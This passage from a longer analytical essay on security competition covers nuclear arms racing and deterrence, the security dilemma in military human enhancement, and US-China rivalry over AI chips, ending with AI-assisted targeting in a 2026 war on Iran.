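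It is less clear that either side could ever have gained much by striking first. Castillo (2021), in *The Cold Comfort of Mutually Assured Destruction*, a review of a book by Green, accepts that the United States could have reduced the damage to itself considerably. But Cold War studies of even limited nuclear attacks estimated tens of millions of casualties on each side. Castillo thinks the United States might have escaped assured destruction but still faced assured retaliation, which would also have been terrible. The prospect of reducing the damage by striking first could also have made crises more dangerous.

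So second-strike forces were less secure than the theorists assumed, but their claim that nobody could win a nuclear war in any useful sense held up fairly well.

### Arms, allies and territory

The claim that states would then stop competing held up much worse. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the world's stockpile at its 1986 peak at about 70,300 nuclear warheads. By then the superpowers had lived with mutual assured destruction for two decades. A 1998 Brookings Institution study put American spending on nuclear weapons and the forces to deliver them at about $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars, over a quarter of the country's military spending since 1940. The superpowers could have deterred each other at what Waltz called a "reasonable cost", but neither chose to.

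One episode fits the theory better. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, capped land-based missiles at 1,054, and Castillo says the United States almost seemed to be taking a break from the arms race. The Soviet Union kept building until it had more missiles than the Americans, who meanwhile moved on to fitting missiles with multiple warheads.

Arms control mostly redirected the contest in those years. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement, signed in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads. The Nixon administration signed it knowing that the United States was ahead in multiple warheads. A few years later, American officials worried that they had made a bad bargain, because the Soviet Union was putting multiple warheads on its heavier missiles. According to Avey, Green's archival research shows that Washington consistently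 used the talks to limit the Soviet advantage in numbers while protecting its own advantage in quality.

Allies and territory kept their value too. The superpowers armed opposing sides in wars from Angola to Afghanistan, long after their missiles could reach each other's territory without foreign bases. In the late 1970s the Carter administration at first judged that the SS-20, a new Soviet missile aimed at Europe, posed no new threat because NATO had other weapons to counter it. West Germany persuaded the Americans that NATO needed to respond, and in 1983 NATO began deploying new missiles in Europe. Castillo suspects that without the American promise to defend Europe, the superpowers would still have raced, but much less intensely.

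The arsenals shrank after the politics changed. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, set out to end the confrontation with the West, and the two sides signed major reduction treaties in 1987 and 1991. Kristensen and colleagues find that the great majority of the reduction came in the 1990s. Nuclear weapons had already existed for forty years when Gorbachev took office, so their existence alone cannot explain why the race ended when it did, though feeling safe from invasion may have made it easier for him to take the risk.

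### China's build-up and the end of New START

Nine states had about 12,187 warheads at the beginning of 2026. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

| | Warheads available for use | Total, including retired |
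|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |

*Estimates for early 2026 from Kristensen and colleagues.*

China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. For decades it kept a few hundred warheads, mostly in storage, much as Waltz would have advised. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) report an American assessment that China has now loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. They estimate that it has perhaps 34 warheads deployed, and think the expansion appears intended to strengthen its second strike. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (SIPRI, 2026) adds that China could have at least as many intercontinental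 missiles as Russia or the United States by about 2030. Even with 1,000 warheads, it would have only about a quarter as many as either of them.

If China wants only to be sure it can retaliate, it is seeking the condition that should make competition unnecessary. But its effort has given others reasons to compete. SIPRI reports that advocates in the United States are using China's new missiles to argue for putting more warheads on American ones. Washington is also planning Golden Dome, a missile-defence system estimated to cost $1.2 trillion. If it worked well, it would weaken every other state's ability to retaliate. Russia has tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could fly around such defences. These states face a security dilemma even though they can already destroy one another, or soon will be able to.

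New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says that President Donald Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep respecting the central limits while the two sides negotiated. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The American government wants the next agreement to include China. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* explains that China says the United States and Russia should make substantial cuts first.

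Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The theory of the nuclear revolution starts from this idea, yet all three governments went on building weapons. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but by December there were no negotiations on arms limits.

### Why the competition went on

In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, Lieber and Press (2021) argue that the competition is a sensible response to the situation nuclear states face. A state with a small arsenal needs a bigger one before it can count on retaliating. A state that has reached stalemate must keep working to preserve it, because better sensors, more accurate missiles and, lately, AI may expose weapons that were safe when it built them. The same advances give its rival a reason to try to escape the stalemate.

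They also argue that stalemate does not settle conventional war. A country losing one may threaten or use a few nuclear weapons to stop the fighting, as NATO planned to do if the Soviet army overran West Germany. That requires a larger and more varied arsenal than simple retaliation does. The side with the stronger army then has to prepare for limited nuclear attacks, which also takes more weapons.

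Green puts more weight on uncertainty and domestic politics. Officials in Washington could not be sure whether their weapons would survive an attack, which side was defending the status quo in places such as Berlin, or whether Soviet leaders believed in mutual assured destruction. Paul Nitze, who advised American governments on nuclear policy for four decades, did not believe in it and thought only superiority would keep the peace. A government that doubts stalemate may press harder in a crisis, so even a government that believes in it has to prepare for an opponent that does not. At home, Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter used arms control partly to hold off critics who wanted them to compete less.

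Two further explanations depend more on what states want. The political scientist Mark Bell argues that nuclear weapons make it easier for states to pursue the goals they already had. A secure state may relax, or it may take risks that were once too dangerous. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its nuclear arsenal discouraged other countries from sending troops. The historian Francis Gavin stresses that the United States wanted to act freely around the world and to protect dozens of allies. It therefore needed an arsenal large enough to make its promises to those allies believable. It also worked hard to stop other countries from getting the bomb, since even a small deterrent would limit what the United States could do.

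These explanations are more compatible than their different emphases suggest, but their implications differ. If vulnerable weapons were the only cause of the arms race, a perfectly hidden submarine fleet would end it. But the history of the SS-20 suggests that ambition and alliances matter as much, in which case the contest would continue even with such a fleet.

### Planners and leaders

Craig and Amadae object that Lieber and Press treat military bureaucracies' plans as state policy. American officers drew up plans to win a nuclear war throughout the Cold War. But when war looked possible over Berlin between 1958 and 1961, and over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, American leaders made major concessions to avoid it, despite their huge lead in nuclear weapons. After Cuba, leaders on both sides avoided direct showdowns.

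The two reviewers also argue that a policy can last without being rational. The United States refused to recognize communist China for thirty years and fought for a decade in Vietnam, and most historians now regard both as mistakes. The reviewers suggest that the arms race may have been a similar mistake that jobs and profits helped to sustain, though they admit that this is hard to prove.

The point about crises is strong, although in Cuba the concessions were mutual. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles in return for a public promise not to invade the island and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. The distinction between planners and leaders is harder to sustain for the arms race, because presidents requested the money for these weapons every year and Congress voted for it. Carter himself signed the 1980 directive, which is Craig and Amadae's own example of a move towards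 fighting a nuclear war. Their argument that he changed policy for political reasons, and not because of any new Soviet weapon, is stronger. If they are right, the competition was a choice that a different government might not have made.

Avey accepts more of the critics' case but argues that pressure to compete differs greatly between nuclear states. Britain and France have been content with a few hundred warheads each, while the United States, whose homeland is the safest from conventional attack, has pursued the most ambitious nuclear policy. One possible explanation is that the United States has unusual goals, in which case other states need not copy it. Another, which offensive realists would expect, is that any state that dominated its own region would behave this way, in which case a stronger China may do the same. China's nuclear build-up since Avey wrote in 2023 makes the second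 explanation look somewhat more likely, though China may only be seeking a secure second strike.

Avey's other argument explains why intense competition might stop short of war. Even if neither government would choose to use nuclear weapons, a crisis might escalate through an accident, a false alarm or an officer acting without orders. Leaders rarely think about this in peacetime, but as a crisis deepens and forces go on alert, they discover how little they control and draw back. During the Cuban crisis an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and President Kennedy remarked that "there's always some sonofabitch who doesn't get the word".

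This fits the record well, since the superpowers competed hard for forty years and became cautious when war was close. Avey acknowledges that it also implies governments would have less reason to avoid fighting if they became confident that they could control nuclear escalation. Green raises the further problem that organizations prone to losing control in a crisis may also lose it in peacetime.

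### The wars between nuclear states

No two great powers have fought a major war against each other since 1945, and the historian John Lewis Gaddis called this period "the long peace". But nuclear-armed states have fought on a smaller scale:

- **1969:** Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river, five years after China's first nuclear test. Avey puts battlefield deaths at probably under 100. Afterwards Moscow hinted that it might attack Chinese nuclear sites.
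- **1999:** Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir, near Kargil, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. India drove them back but kept its aircraft on its own side of the line. The Correlates of War project, a standard database, lists this as the only war between two nuclear-armed states.
- **2019 and 2020:** Indian aircraft bombed a site inside Pakistan, which shot down an Indian fighter the next day. The year after, at least 24 Indian and Chinese soldiers died in a fight with clubs and stones on the two countries' disputed border.
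- **2025:** In a short conflict in May, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles. SIPRI notes that both sides took steps to avoid escalation.

Theorists call the pattern the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to fight a small one. In 1958 Eisenhower heard mutual deterrence described as an umbrella under which small wars could go on, and he doubted the idea. Bell thinks that nuclear weapons emboldened Pakistan before Kargil. The fighting stayed limited each time, which supports Avey. But India struck much more sensitive targets in 2025 than in 1999, so its leaders seem to have become less afraid of escalation with experience.

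### Whether the long peace was luck

Major wars are rare, so a long gap between them may mean little. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested this in 2018 using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The deadliest quarter of these wars broke out about once every six years until 1939 and about once every thirteen years after that. Random sequences of wars often contain quiet stretches as long as the post-war one. Clauset calculated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years before researchers could statistically distinguish it from chance.

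The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was similarly sceptical in *Only the Dead* (2019). He found that wars have not become less deadly once they start, and that states used force against each other at least as often during the Cold War as before it. The rate fell only after the Cold War ended, the opposite of what one would expect if nuclear stalemate were calming relations between states in general.

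Both studies covered all states, most of which have no nuclear weapons, while the theory concerns pairs of states that do. Great-power wars give a narrower test. Mearsheimer counts nine between 1800 and 1945. If they had kept breaking out at random at that rate, the chance of none in the next 81 years would have been under 1 per cent.

However, before 1945 there were usually about six great powers, which makes fifteen pairs that could fight. There was only one pair during the Cold War, none while the United States was the sole great power, and three since 2017. If the average war before 1945 involved three hostile pairs, any given pair fought about once in 80 years. The pairs since 1945 have had about 73 years in total in which to fight, so the chance of no war rises to about 40 per cent. On these rough assumptions, luck or having fewer great powers would explain the peace quite well. Waltz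 himself credited the drop from many great powers to two, as well as the bomb.

This calculation probably overstates the role of luck. It treats every pair of states alike, though many pairs before 1945 were friendly, and the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies for almost all of the Cold War. Evidence about how leaders reasoned also matters more here than the statistics. Kennedy and Khrushchev both feared nuclear war in 1962 and made concessions to avoid it. But fear would not have been enough without some luck. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

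Nuclear weapons therefore probably made war between great powers less likely, though nobody can say by how much. Security competition continued, because those powers still planned and armed against each other, recruited allies and looked for a way to escape the stalemate. The superpowers stopped competing for a while when the Soviet Union gave up the contest, but great powers have since started again.

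## Human enhancement and the transhuman security dilemma

Human enhancement would change people themselves, whereas railways, bombers and nuclear weapons changed what states could do to each other but not the people who commanded them. The term covers drugs, implants, gene editing and other interventions that take a healthy person beyond the normal human range, unlike medical treatment, which restores what illness or injury has taken away. If rivalry comes partly from human nature, one of the three sources of war that Waltz distinguished, enhancement might remove a cause that no treaty or weapon can affect.

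*The Transhuman Security Dilemma* (McIntosh, 2010) makes the most direct case against this hope. Daniel McIntosh, a political scientist, took the word "transhuman" from a movement that wants to make powerful enhancements widely available. He argues that the present system of competing states will shape how people develop these technologies. Posthumans, future beings whose basic capacities far exceed those of present humans, would therefore inherit the competition, and politics "will not be transcended".

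### McIntosh's argument

The argument starts with demand for enhancement. People like to feel stronger, calmer or more alert, and companies profit from selling them that feeling. By 2010 companies were already selling drugs to people who were not ill, and a firm that held back would lose business to one that did not. Armies want soldiers who need less food and sleep. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had a programme to keep a soldier's mind working for at least 96 hours without sleep, and potentially for more than 168.

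A government that sees little need for enhanced soldiers or workers may still want them for fear that a rival will get them first. Its programme then alarms the rival, which creates a security dilemma.

A ban would solve the problem if governments could enforce it, but McIntosh thinks they could not, because biotechnology is likely to spread as computing did, from a few large centres to small laboratories and hobbyists. Countries with lax rules could attract customers as tax havens do. McIntosh cites a 2004 survey of thirty countries that found no two with the same regulations in this field.

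Countries would also disagree about what counts as an improvement. A dictator would choose different changes for a population than its members would, and a fundamentalist society would choose different changes than a liberal one. McIntosh imagines a "clash of genomes" and points out that parents who chose the sex of their babies had already altered the sex ratio in some countries.

The last step concerns people using the technology to make themselves gentler. Each group might see some value in becoming more empathetic or less aggressive, but unless everyone made the same change, those who did not would have the advantage, and "in a world of sheep, the wolves rule". An elite could not safely tame everyone else either, because its members would also be imperfect and would compete with one another.

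### Which steps depend on anarchy

People would want to feel better and to make a profit even under a world government. Both motives operate today inside countries whose governments can license, tax or forbid a product, and governments do keep many profitable drugs off the market. These motives explain why enhancement would spread, but they do not make states enemies.

Anarchy contributes to states' fear of falling behind and makes a ban on enhancement hard to enforce, because no authority can inspect a rival's laboratories against its will or punish it for what inspectors find. A clash of genomes, or conflict between societies that have enhanced themselves differently, depends on how those societies see one another rather than on anarchy or human nature. Two such countries could stay friendly, as countries with different religions often do.

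The passage about wolves relies on both human nature and anarchy, since it assumes that some people will stay aggressive and that nobody can restrain them. It also treats the wish to attack and the ability to fight as the same thing. Yet Sweden has not gone to war with a neighbour since 1814, and for most of that time it kept forces that made it an unattractive target. In *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, Rendall (2022) argues that a state can survive under many different policies, so competition need not eliminate peaceful states.

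McIntosh's warning therefore applies most strongly to treatments that would leave people unable to fight back. Nuclear deterrence, for example, works only if a rival believes a government would retaliate, and a rival would not expect retaliation from a leader who could not bear to hurt anyone. A treatment that removed the appetite for conquest but left the will to resist would be much less dangerous to the country that adopted it, especially where defence has the advantage.

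McIntosh also says that posthumans will carry traces of us, as we carry traces of our animal ancestors. This is more an analogy than an argument, because people who could redesign their descendants might remove those traces. McIntosh's better argument is that nobody can edit the danger out of the genome because it comes from competition itself, so the thesis depends mainly on anarchy.

### Drugs, DARPA and brain implants

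Stimulants are the best precedent for military human enhancement. The German army and air force received about 35 million methamphetamine tablets between April and July 1940, during the campaign in the west, and British and American forces issued amphetamine later in the war. Armies adopted these drugs quickly and without much debate. But Germany tightened its controls in 1941 because doctors worried about addiction and exhaustion. The drugs did not decide the war. *Transhumanism and War* (Al-Rodhan, 2015) reports that amphetamine became widely available to American troops in the 1960s and the United States later looked for something safer. Its troops first used modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Britain's defence ministry bought an estimated 24,000 modafinil tablets in 2004.

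DARPA's more ambitious projects have produced much less than promised. The programme to keep soldiers sharp for a week without sleep did not lead to a drug that can do it. Al-Rodhan describes an Air Force experiment, made public in 2014, in which mild electric brain stimulation worked better than caffeine and kept people alert for up to 30 hours. Research on soldiers' metabolism helped create an energy drink that athletes can now buy. A project to let soldiers climb walls like lizards resulted in hand-held paddles. The American special forces' plan for an "Iron Man" suit, which began in 2013, ended in 2019 without a suit fit for combat.

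McIntosh's appendix lists dated forecasts, which are the median guesses of people who took part in conferences of the US National Science Foundation.

| Expected by | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Changes to soldiers' biochemistry that improve endurance, survival and performance | Drugs with temporary effects |
| 2020 | Uninhabited combat vehicles | Drones are among the main weapons in Ukraine |
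| 2025 | A human body that is more durable and energetic, easier to repair, and more resistant to stress and ageing | Better prostheses and wound care, but no general improvement |
| 2045 | Soldiers control weapons by thought | Paralysed patients control cursors and robotic arms |

The forecast about machines came true, but most of the forecasts about human enhancement did not. Armies can test drones to destruction and quickly replace them, whereas a soldier must consent to enhancement, or at least obey an order to undergo it, and then live with any side effects for decades.

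Brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands, have advanced the most. In DARPA-funded work, a paralysed woman moved a robotic arm through brain implants in 2012 and later steered a simulated fighter aircraft. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, put its first implant into a person in January 2024, and Chinese teams were running similar trials by 2025. The patients had severe disabilities, which made the risk of brain surgery worthwhile, but a healthy soldier who can use a screen and a joystick has much less to gain.

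A faster link between brain and machine could also be harmful in a crisis. The Arms Control Association's *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* asks what Stanislav Petrov would have done in 1983 if an implant had connected him more closely to the computer that falsely reported American missiles. Petrov was useful because he was separate from the system and doubted it.

### What governments say about falling behind

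Official documents contain nearly every step of McIntosh's reasoning. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), written with German defence planners, warned that countries might have to use these technologies or surrender influence, prosperity and security to those that did. It also said that potential adversaries would not follow the same ethical and legal rules, that ethicists and public opinion should not decide the matter, and that careless management could lead to a new arms race. A UK Strategic Command blog post (2021) added that falling behind in augmentation could be even more dangerous than falling behind in cyber warfare.

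The same report gives reasons for calm, though. It does not represent British or German policy. It ranks genetics and brain interfaces, which it thinks could bring the most change, among the least mature technologies, and says that armies could gain a great deal at low cost from better sleep, food and hydration. It also says that a state may not need enhancements of its own to protect itself against a rival's. This is a serious difficulty for the idea of a race, because if drones are the best answer to stronger soldiers, a rival's programme creates pressure to buy drones rather than to enhance soldiers.

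France went further in setting limits. The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020) told the government to prohibit:

- genetic or eugenic practices for augmenting soldiers;
- mental changes that would affect a soldier's free will in deciding to fire;
- anything likely to cause a loss of humaneness or to prevent a return to civilian life;
- any augmentation whose side effects nobody had researched.

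The committee also said that France must not inhibit research, in case its forces fell behind. It worried about losing status relative to allies as well as enemies, so fear of attack was not its only motive. Florence Parly, the armed forces minister, summed up the policy as yes to Iron Man's armour and no to Spider-Man's genetic mutation (Philosophie Magazine, 2021). The Independent reported her as saying that the army had no current plans for invasive changes, but that "not everyone has our scruples".

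According to *Yes to Iron Man, No to Spiderman!* (2025), from IRSEM, the French defence ministry's research institute, the committee wanted to prevent abuses without a prohibition that could harm France's strategic position. Bensaude-Vincent, Hirsch and Kostarelos (2021) objected in *Soldat « augmenté », humain minoré* that nothing could justify modifying a soldier's human characteristics. The committee's limits are also easy to move, because it asked for periodic reviews of its opinion and allowed commanders to override a soldier's consent in defined situations.

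American writers have used stronger language. In *Augmentation Nation*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, Davis, Dajee and Bhayana (2025) urge the United States to treat enhancement as a field of defence on a par with cyber or space, because "delay is decline". They say that China could lead the world in biological enhancement and its military uses by 2030. Their evidence for Chinese military programmes is thin, consisting largely of what institutes are "reportedly" pursuing. They also acknowledge that Russia's economy and scientific base make breakthroughs there unlikely.

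### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. They were the first known people with deliberate genetic changes that they could pass on to their children. McIntosh had cited a 2004 estimate that such experiments on humans were at least fifteen years away, and it was wrong by only a year.

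Governments responded to He Jiankui's editing of human embryos by restricting or discouraging such work, which is evidence against a race between states to enhance their populations. In such a race, China would have had reason to protect him and other states to copy him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and a law that took effect in 2021 made it a crime to implant edited embryos. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos too, Russia's health ministry called it premature. The World Health Organization asked regulators everywhere not to allow further work of this kind until people had properly considered its implications. A 2020 survey found that about seventy countries prohibited heritable editing and none expressly permitted it.

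Davis and colleagues read the affair differently, as a sign that China is willing to push the limits of biological experimentation. He Jiankui's project exposed weak oversight, but his punishment and the new law are evidence against the idea that Beijing wanted such experiments to continue.

Governments also gave up little by showing restraint, because the edit gave no military or economic advantage, the technique could cause unintended mutations, and the twins would not be adults until 2036. Nobody knows whether governments would show the same restraint with a safe edit that raised intelligence. In 2025 American start-ups were raising money to research embryo editing to prevent disease, so the pressure on these rules currently comes more from business than from armies.

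### Whether there is an arms race

In an arms race, each side builds more because the other does. By that definition there was no race in human enhancement by late 2026, since no state was known to have altered its soldiers' genes or put implants in healthy soldiers to make them fight better. The drugs, wearable sensors and exoskeletons in use or on trial are modest, and none has forced a rival to respond.

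States compete over the underlying science. In December 2021 the United States restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes, partly over what it called "purported brain-control weaponry". In February 2024 President Joe Biden ordered limits on the sale of Americans' genetic data to countries of concern. An essay published by The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, supported the order and warned that international conventions were unprepared for a genetic arms race. Governments usually try to keep a technology from rivals when they expect it to matter, even if it does not work yet.

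McIntosh was therefore largely right about how governments would reason, but too optimistic about how soon there would be enhancements worth competing for. Fear of falling behind has led governments to fund research and made them unwilling to rule out human enhancement. So far, that fear has not outweighed the medical risks, the ethical objections and the availability of machines that do the job better.

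### Whether states could agree on limits

Haiden (2022), in *Regulating Human Enhancement Technologies*, asks what would have to change before ethical arguments could affect state policy. In one example, two hostile countries are each considering a treatment that switches off their soldiers' empathy. A group of ethicists in each country promises the other group that it will sabotage its own country's plan. Even if both groups are sincere, one may fail, and the group that succeeds will have left its own country facing soldiers without empathy.

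Haiden considers three ways to soften anarchy and rejects them all:

- **International institutions** make cheating costly, because states know they will need one another's cooperation again. But Haiden expects that the gains from enhancement could be large enough to outweigh this, and that the leading countries would not join. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer won almost universal support, but substitutes for the chemicals were already available.
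- **Democracy** seems to prevent wars between democracies, but they still compete for markets. Voters who feared losing their jobs to an enhanced workforce abroad might remove a government that refused to keep up.
- **Norms** spread most easily when they do not threaten a state's power, as with votes for women. American officers considered using atomic weapons in Korea even as a taboo against them was forming.

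The remaining option is a world state. Haiden accepts that it might become a tyranny no one could escape or collapse into civil war, and wants it to form without force, through a slow change in people's loyalties.

A world state would be much harder to achieve than the regulation it is meant to make possible. Governments that trusted one another enough to merge could presumably also agree on rules for gene editing. A world state would also still have to find hidden laboratories. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed real-time worldwide surveillance as one way to prevent catastrophe, but an essay in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs (2023) objects that this would destroy the privacy and liberty it was supposed to save.

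History partly supports Haiden's doubts about treaties. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly expanded its programme. Anti-doping rules in sport have worked somewhat better. Russia ran a doping scheme for its athletes and tampered with samples at the 2014 Winter Olympics, but the World Anti-Doping Agency, an international body with no police force, helped to expose it. The penalties were mild, and only medals were at stake. Still, many enhancements would leave traces in blood or DNA, so inspectors could detect them if governments let them take samples.

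Haiden also argues that enhancing a population is not an act of war, and that other states have no more reason to see it as aggressive than to see school spending that way. Haiden concludes that nobody would punish it. The argument also suggests that most enhancements would frighten rivals less than missiles do, and so produce a milder security dilemma.

### Equal law for unequal people

Some opponents of enhancement fear a different conflict, a security dilemma between enhanced and ordinary humans. McIntosh quotes the lawyer George Annas and two colleagues, who predicted that posthumans might see ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might attack first to prevent it.

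The science writer Ronald Bailey replied in 2004 that political equality never rested on biological equality, and that liberal law, which already treats the brilliant and the slow alike, could treat the enhanced the same way. Bostrom added that enhanced people would still be moral agents, and argued that individuals should have broad freedom to choose enhancements for themselves. McIntosh answers that this may hold within a liberal community, but that the world as a whole is not such a community.

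Much depends on whether the division between enhanced and unenhanced people follows national borders. If both kinds of people lived in every country, they would share courts, police and relatives, and Bailey's reply would be quite persuasive. If one country enhanced most of its citizens and its neighbour did not, no shared law would protect the weaker side, and each government could describe the other's people as a different kind of being.

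### Moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu proposed the opposite of what McIntosh fears. They argued in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools, so people care about those close to them and little about strangers or the distant future. They add that modern technology lets a few people kill millions, and that it has always been easier to do harm than good. They think education works too slowly, so scientists should look for biomedical ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. In an earlier paper they wrote that safe treatments of this kind should be obligatory, like education.

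The science does not yet justify much confidence that human enhancement would reduce conflict between states. Early experiments suggested that the hormone oxytocin made people more trusting, but later attempts to repeat the result mostly failed. In 2010 the psychologist Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that oxytocin made people more cooperative towards their own group and more willing to act defensively against a rival group. If that is right, a treatment that made citizens kinder to one another could worsen relations between countries.

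Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that the people who would have to develop and administer moral enhancement need it themselves. States face the additional problem that one of them must go first. As with disarmament, a government would want proof that its rival's officers and leaders had taken the treatment and had not reversed it.

### Would altered minds remove a cause of rivalry?

Whether rivalry between states would survive human enhancement depends on how much of it comes from human nature. In *The evolution of offensive realism* (2016), Johnson and Thayer attribute a great deal of it to human nature. Mearsheimer blames anarchy for self-help, power-seeking and fear, but they match these to egoism, the drive for dominance and bias against outsiders, traits that evolved in humans over millions of years. They cite evidence that about 15 per cent of men in small-scale indigenous societies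 died in warfare. In their view, offensive realism "may really be describing the nature of the human species", and anarchy only removes the constraints on that nature.

If evolved traits drive rivalry between states, a technology that weakened those traits would act on the cause of rivalry. It might prevent some of the wars that Mearsheimer's theory explains badly, in which leaders seek dominance even though it ruins their own countries. Johnson and Thayer suggest that such leaders may be following drives that helped hunter-gatherers but no longer help people today.

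However, their own account makes the remedy less promising. They describe the traits as good solutions to the problem of living without protection, and states under anarchy would still have that problem. An unambitious government with no bias against foreigners could still calculate that a stronger neighbour might one day attack. Mearsheimer's theory requires only this calculation, which was a large part of Germany's reasoning about Russia's railways in 1914.

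Johnson and Thayer also think leaders show these traits more than other people do, because ambitious people seek power, competition for office favours the ruthless, and power makes people more domineering. Treating the general population might therefore change little, or even help the few who avoided treatment to reach the top. The threat from McIntosh's wolves would then exist within countries as well as between them.

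Johnson and Thayer add that the traits are not fixed. People in secure surroundings, such as the peaceful democracies of Western Europe, show them less, so they suggest designing institutions that encourage cooperation. France and Germany stopped being rivals without any change in their citizens' biology, which is evidence that changing people's circumstances can achieve much of what moral enhancement promises, with less risk.

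Jervis argued that peaceful leaders cannot bind their successors. Unlike institutions, a heritable genetic change would pass to later generations without anyone having to renew it. However, a later government with the same tools could edit it out, and about seventy countries had prohibited heritable editing by 2020.

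## The United States, China and the development of AI

Governments have found few human enhancements worth racing for, but they talk openly of a race in artificial intelligence (AI), software that does mental work people would otherwise do. American companies make the strongest systems, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. Companies in both countries train these systems, called models, on thousands of specialized chips.

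Rivalry between states is one of three pressures driving AI development. The others are competition among companies for customers and investors, and the portrayal of AI by politicians and executives as a race that one country must win.

The same person can act on all three. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "America must win the global AI competition" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Nvidia also had permission to sell some of its chips to China.

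### Chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, without a licence. A few weeks earlier Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The controls cannot have been a response to ChatGPT, the chatbot that set off the commercial AI boom, because it came out at the end of November.

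Since then Washington has loosened and tightened the controls. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the repeated loosening as a sign that the American government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing.

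On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chip exports. Until then, Chinese companies could rent time in Malaysia on chips they could not import. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The largest training centres have more than 100,000. Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which American officials suspect of letting chips through to China. The government issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping.

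Enforcement of US chip export controls has been weak. Nvidia's Jensen Huang admitted at a Senate hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, and said the source was "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Much of the hearing was about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been slow to restrict the company, and Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect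 Access to American AI* (2026).

Keeping the best technology from a rival is one of the clearest signs of security competition, and US controls on chip exports to China have lasted through two administrations of different parties. Both parties in Congress want tighter controls, and pending bills would let Congress review chip sales to China and have the Commerce Department track where chips end up. But the US government has also taken a share of the revenue from these sales, which it would hardly have done if it saw the chips mainly as a matter of survival.

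### AI in the war on Iran

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to pick out objects in drone footage. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, then built the main version. In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek.

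One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings. The system reportedly ran Claude, a general-purpose model that the American company Anthropic sells to ordinary businesses.

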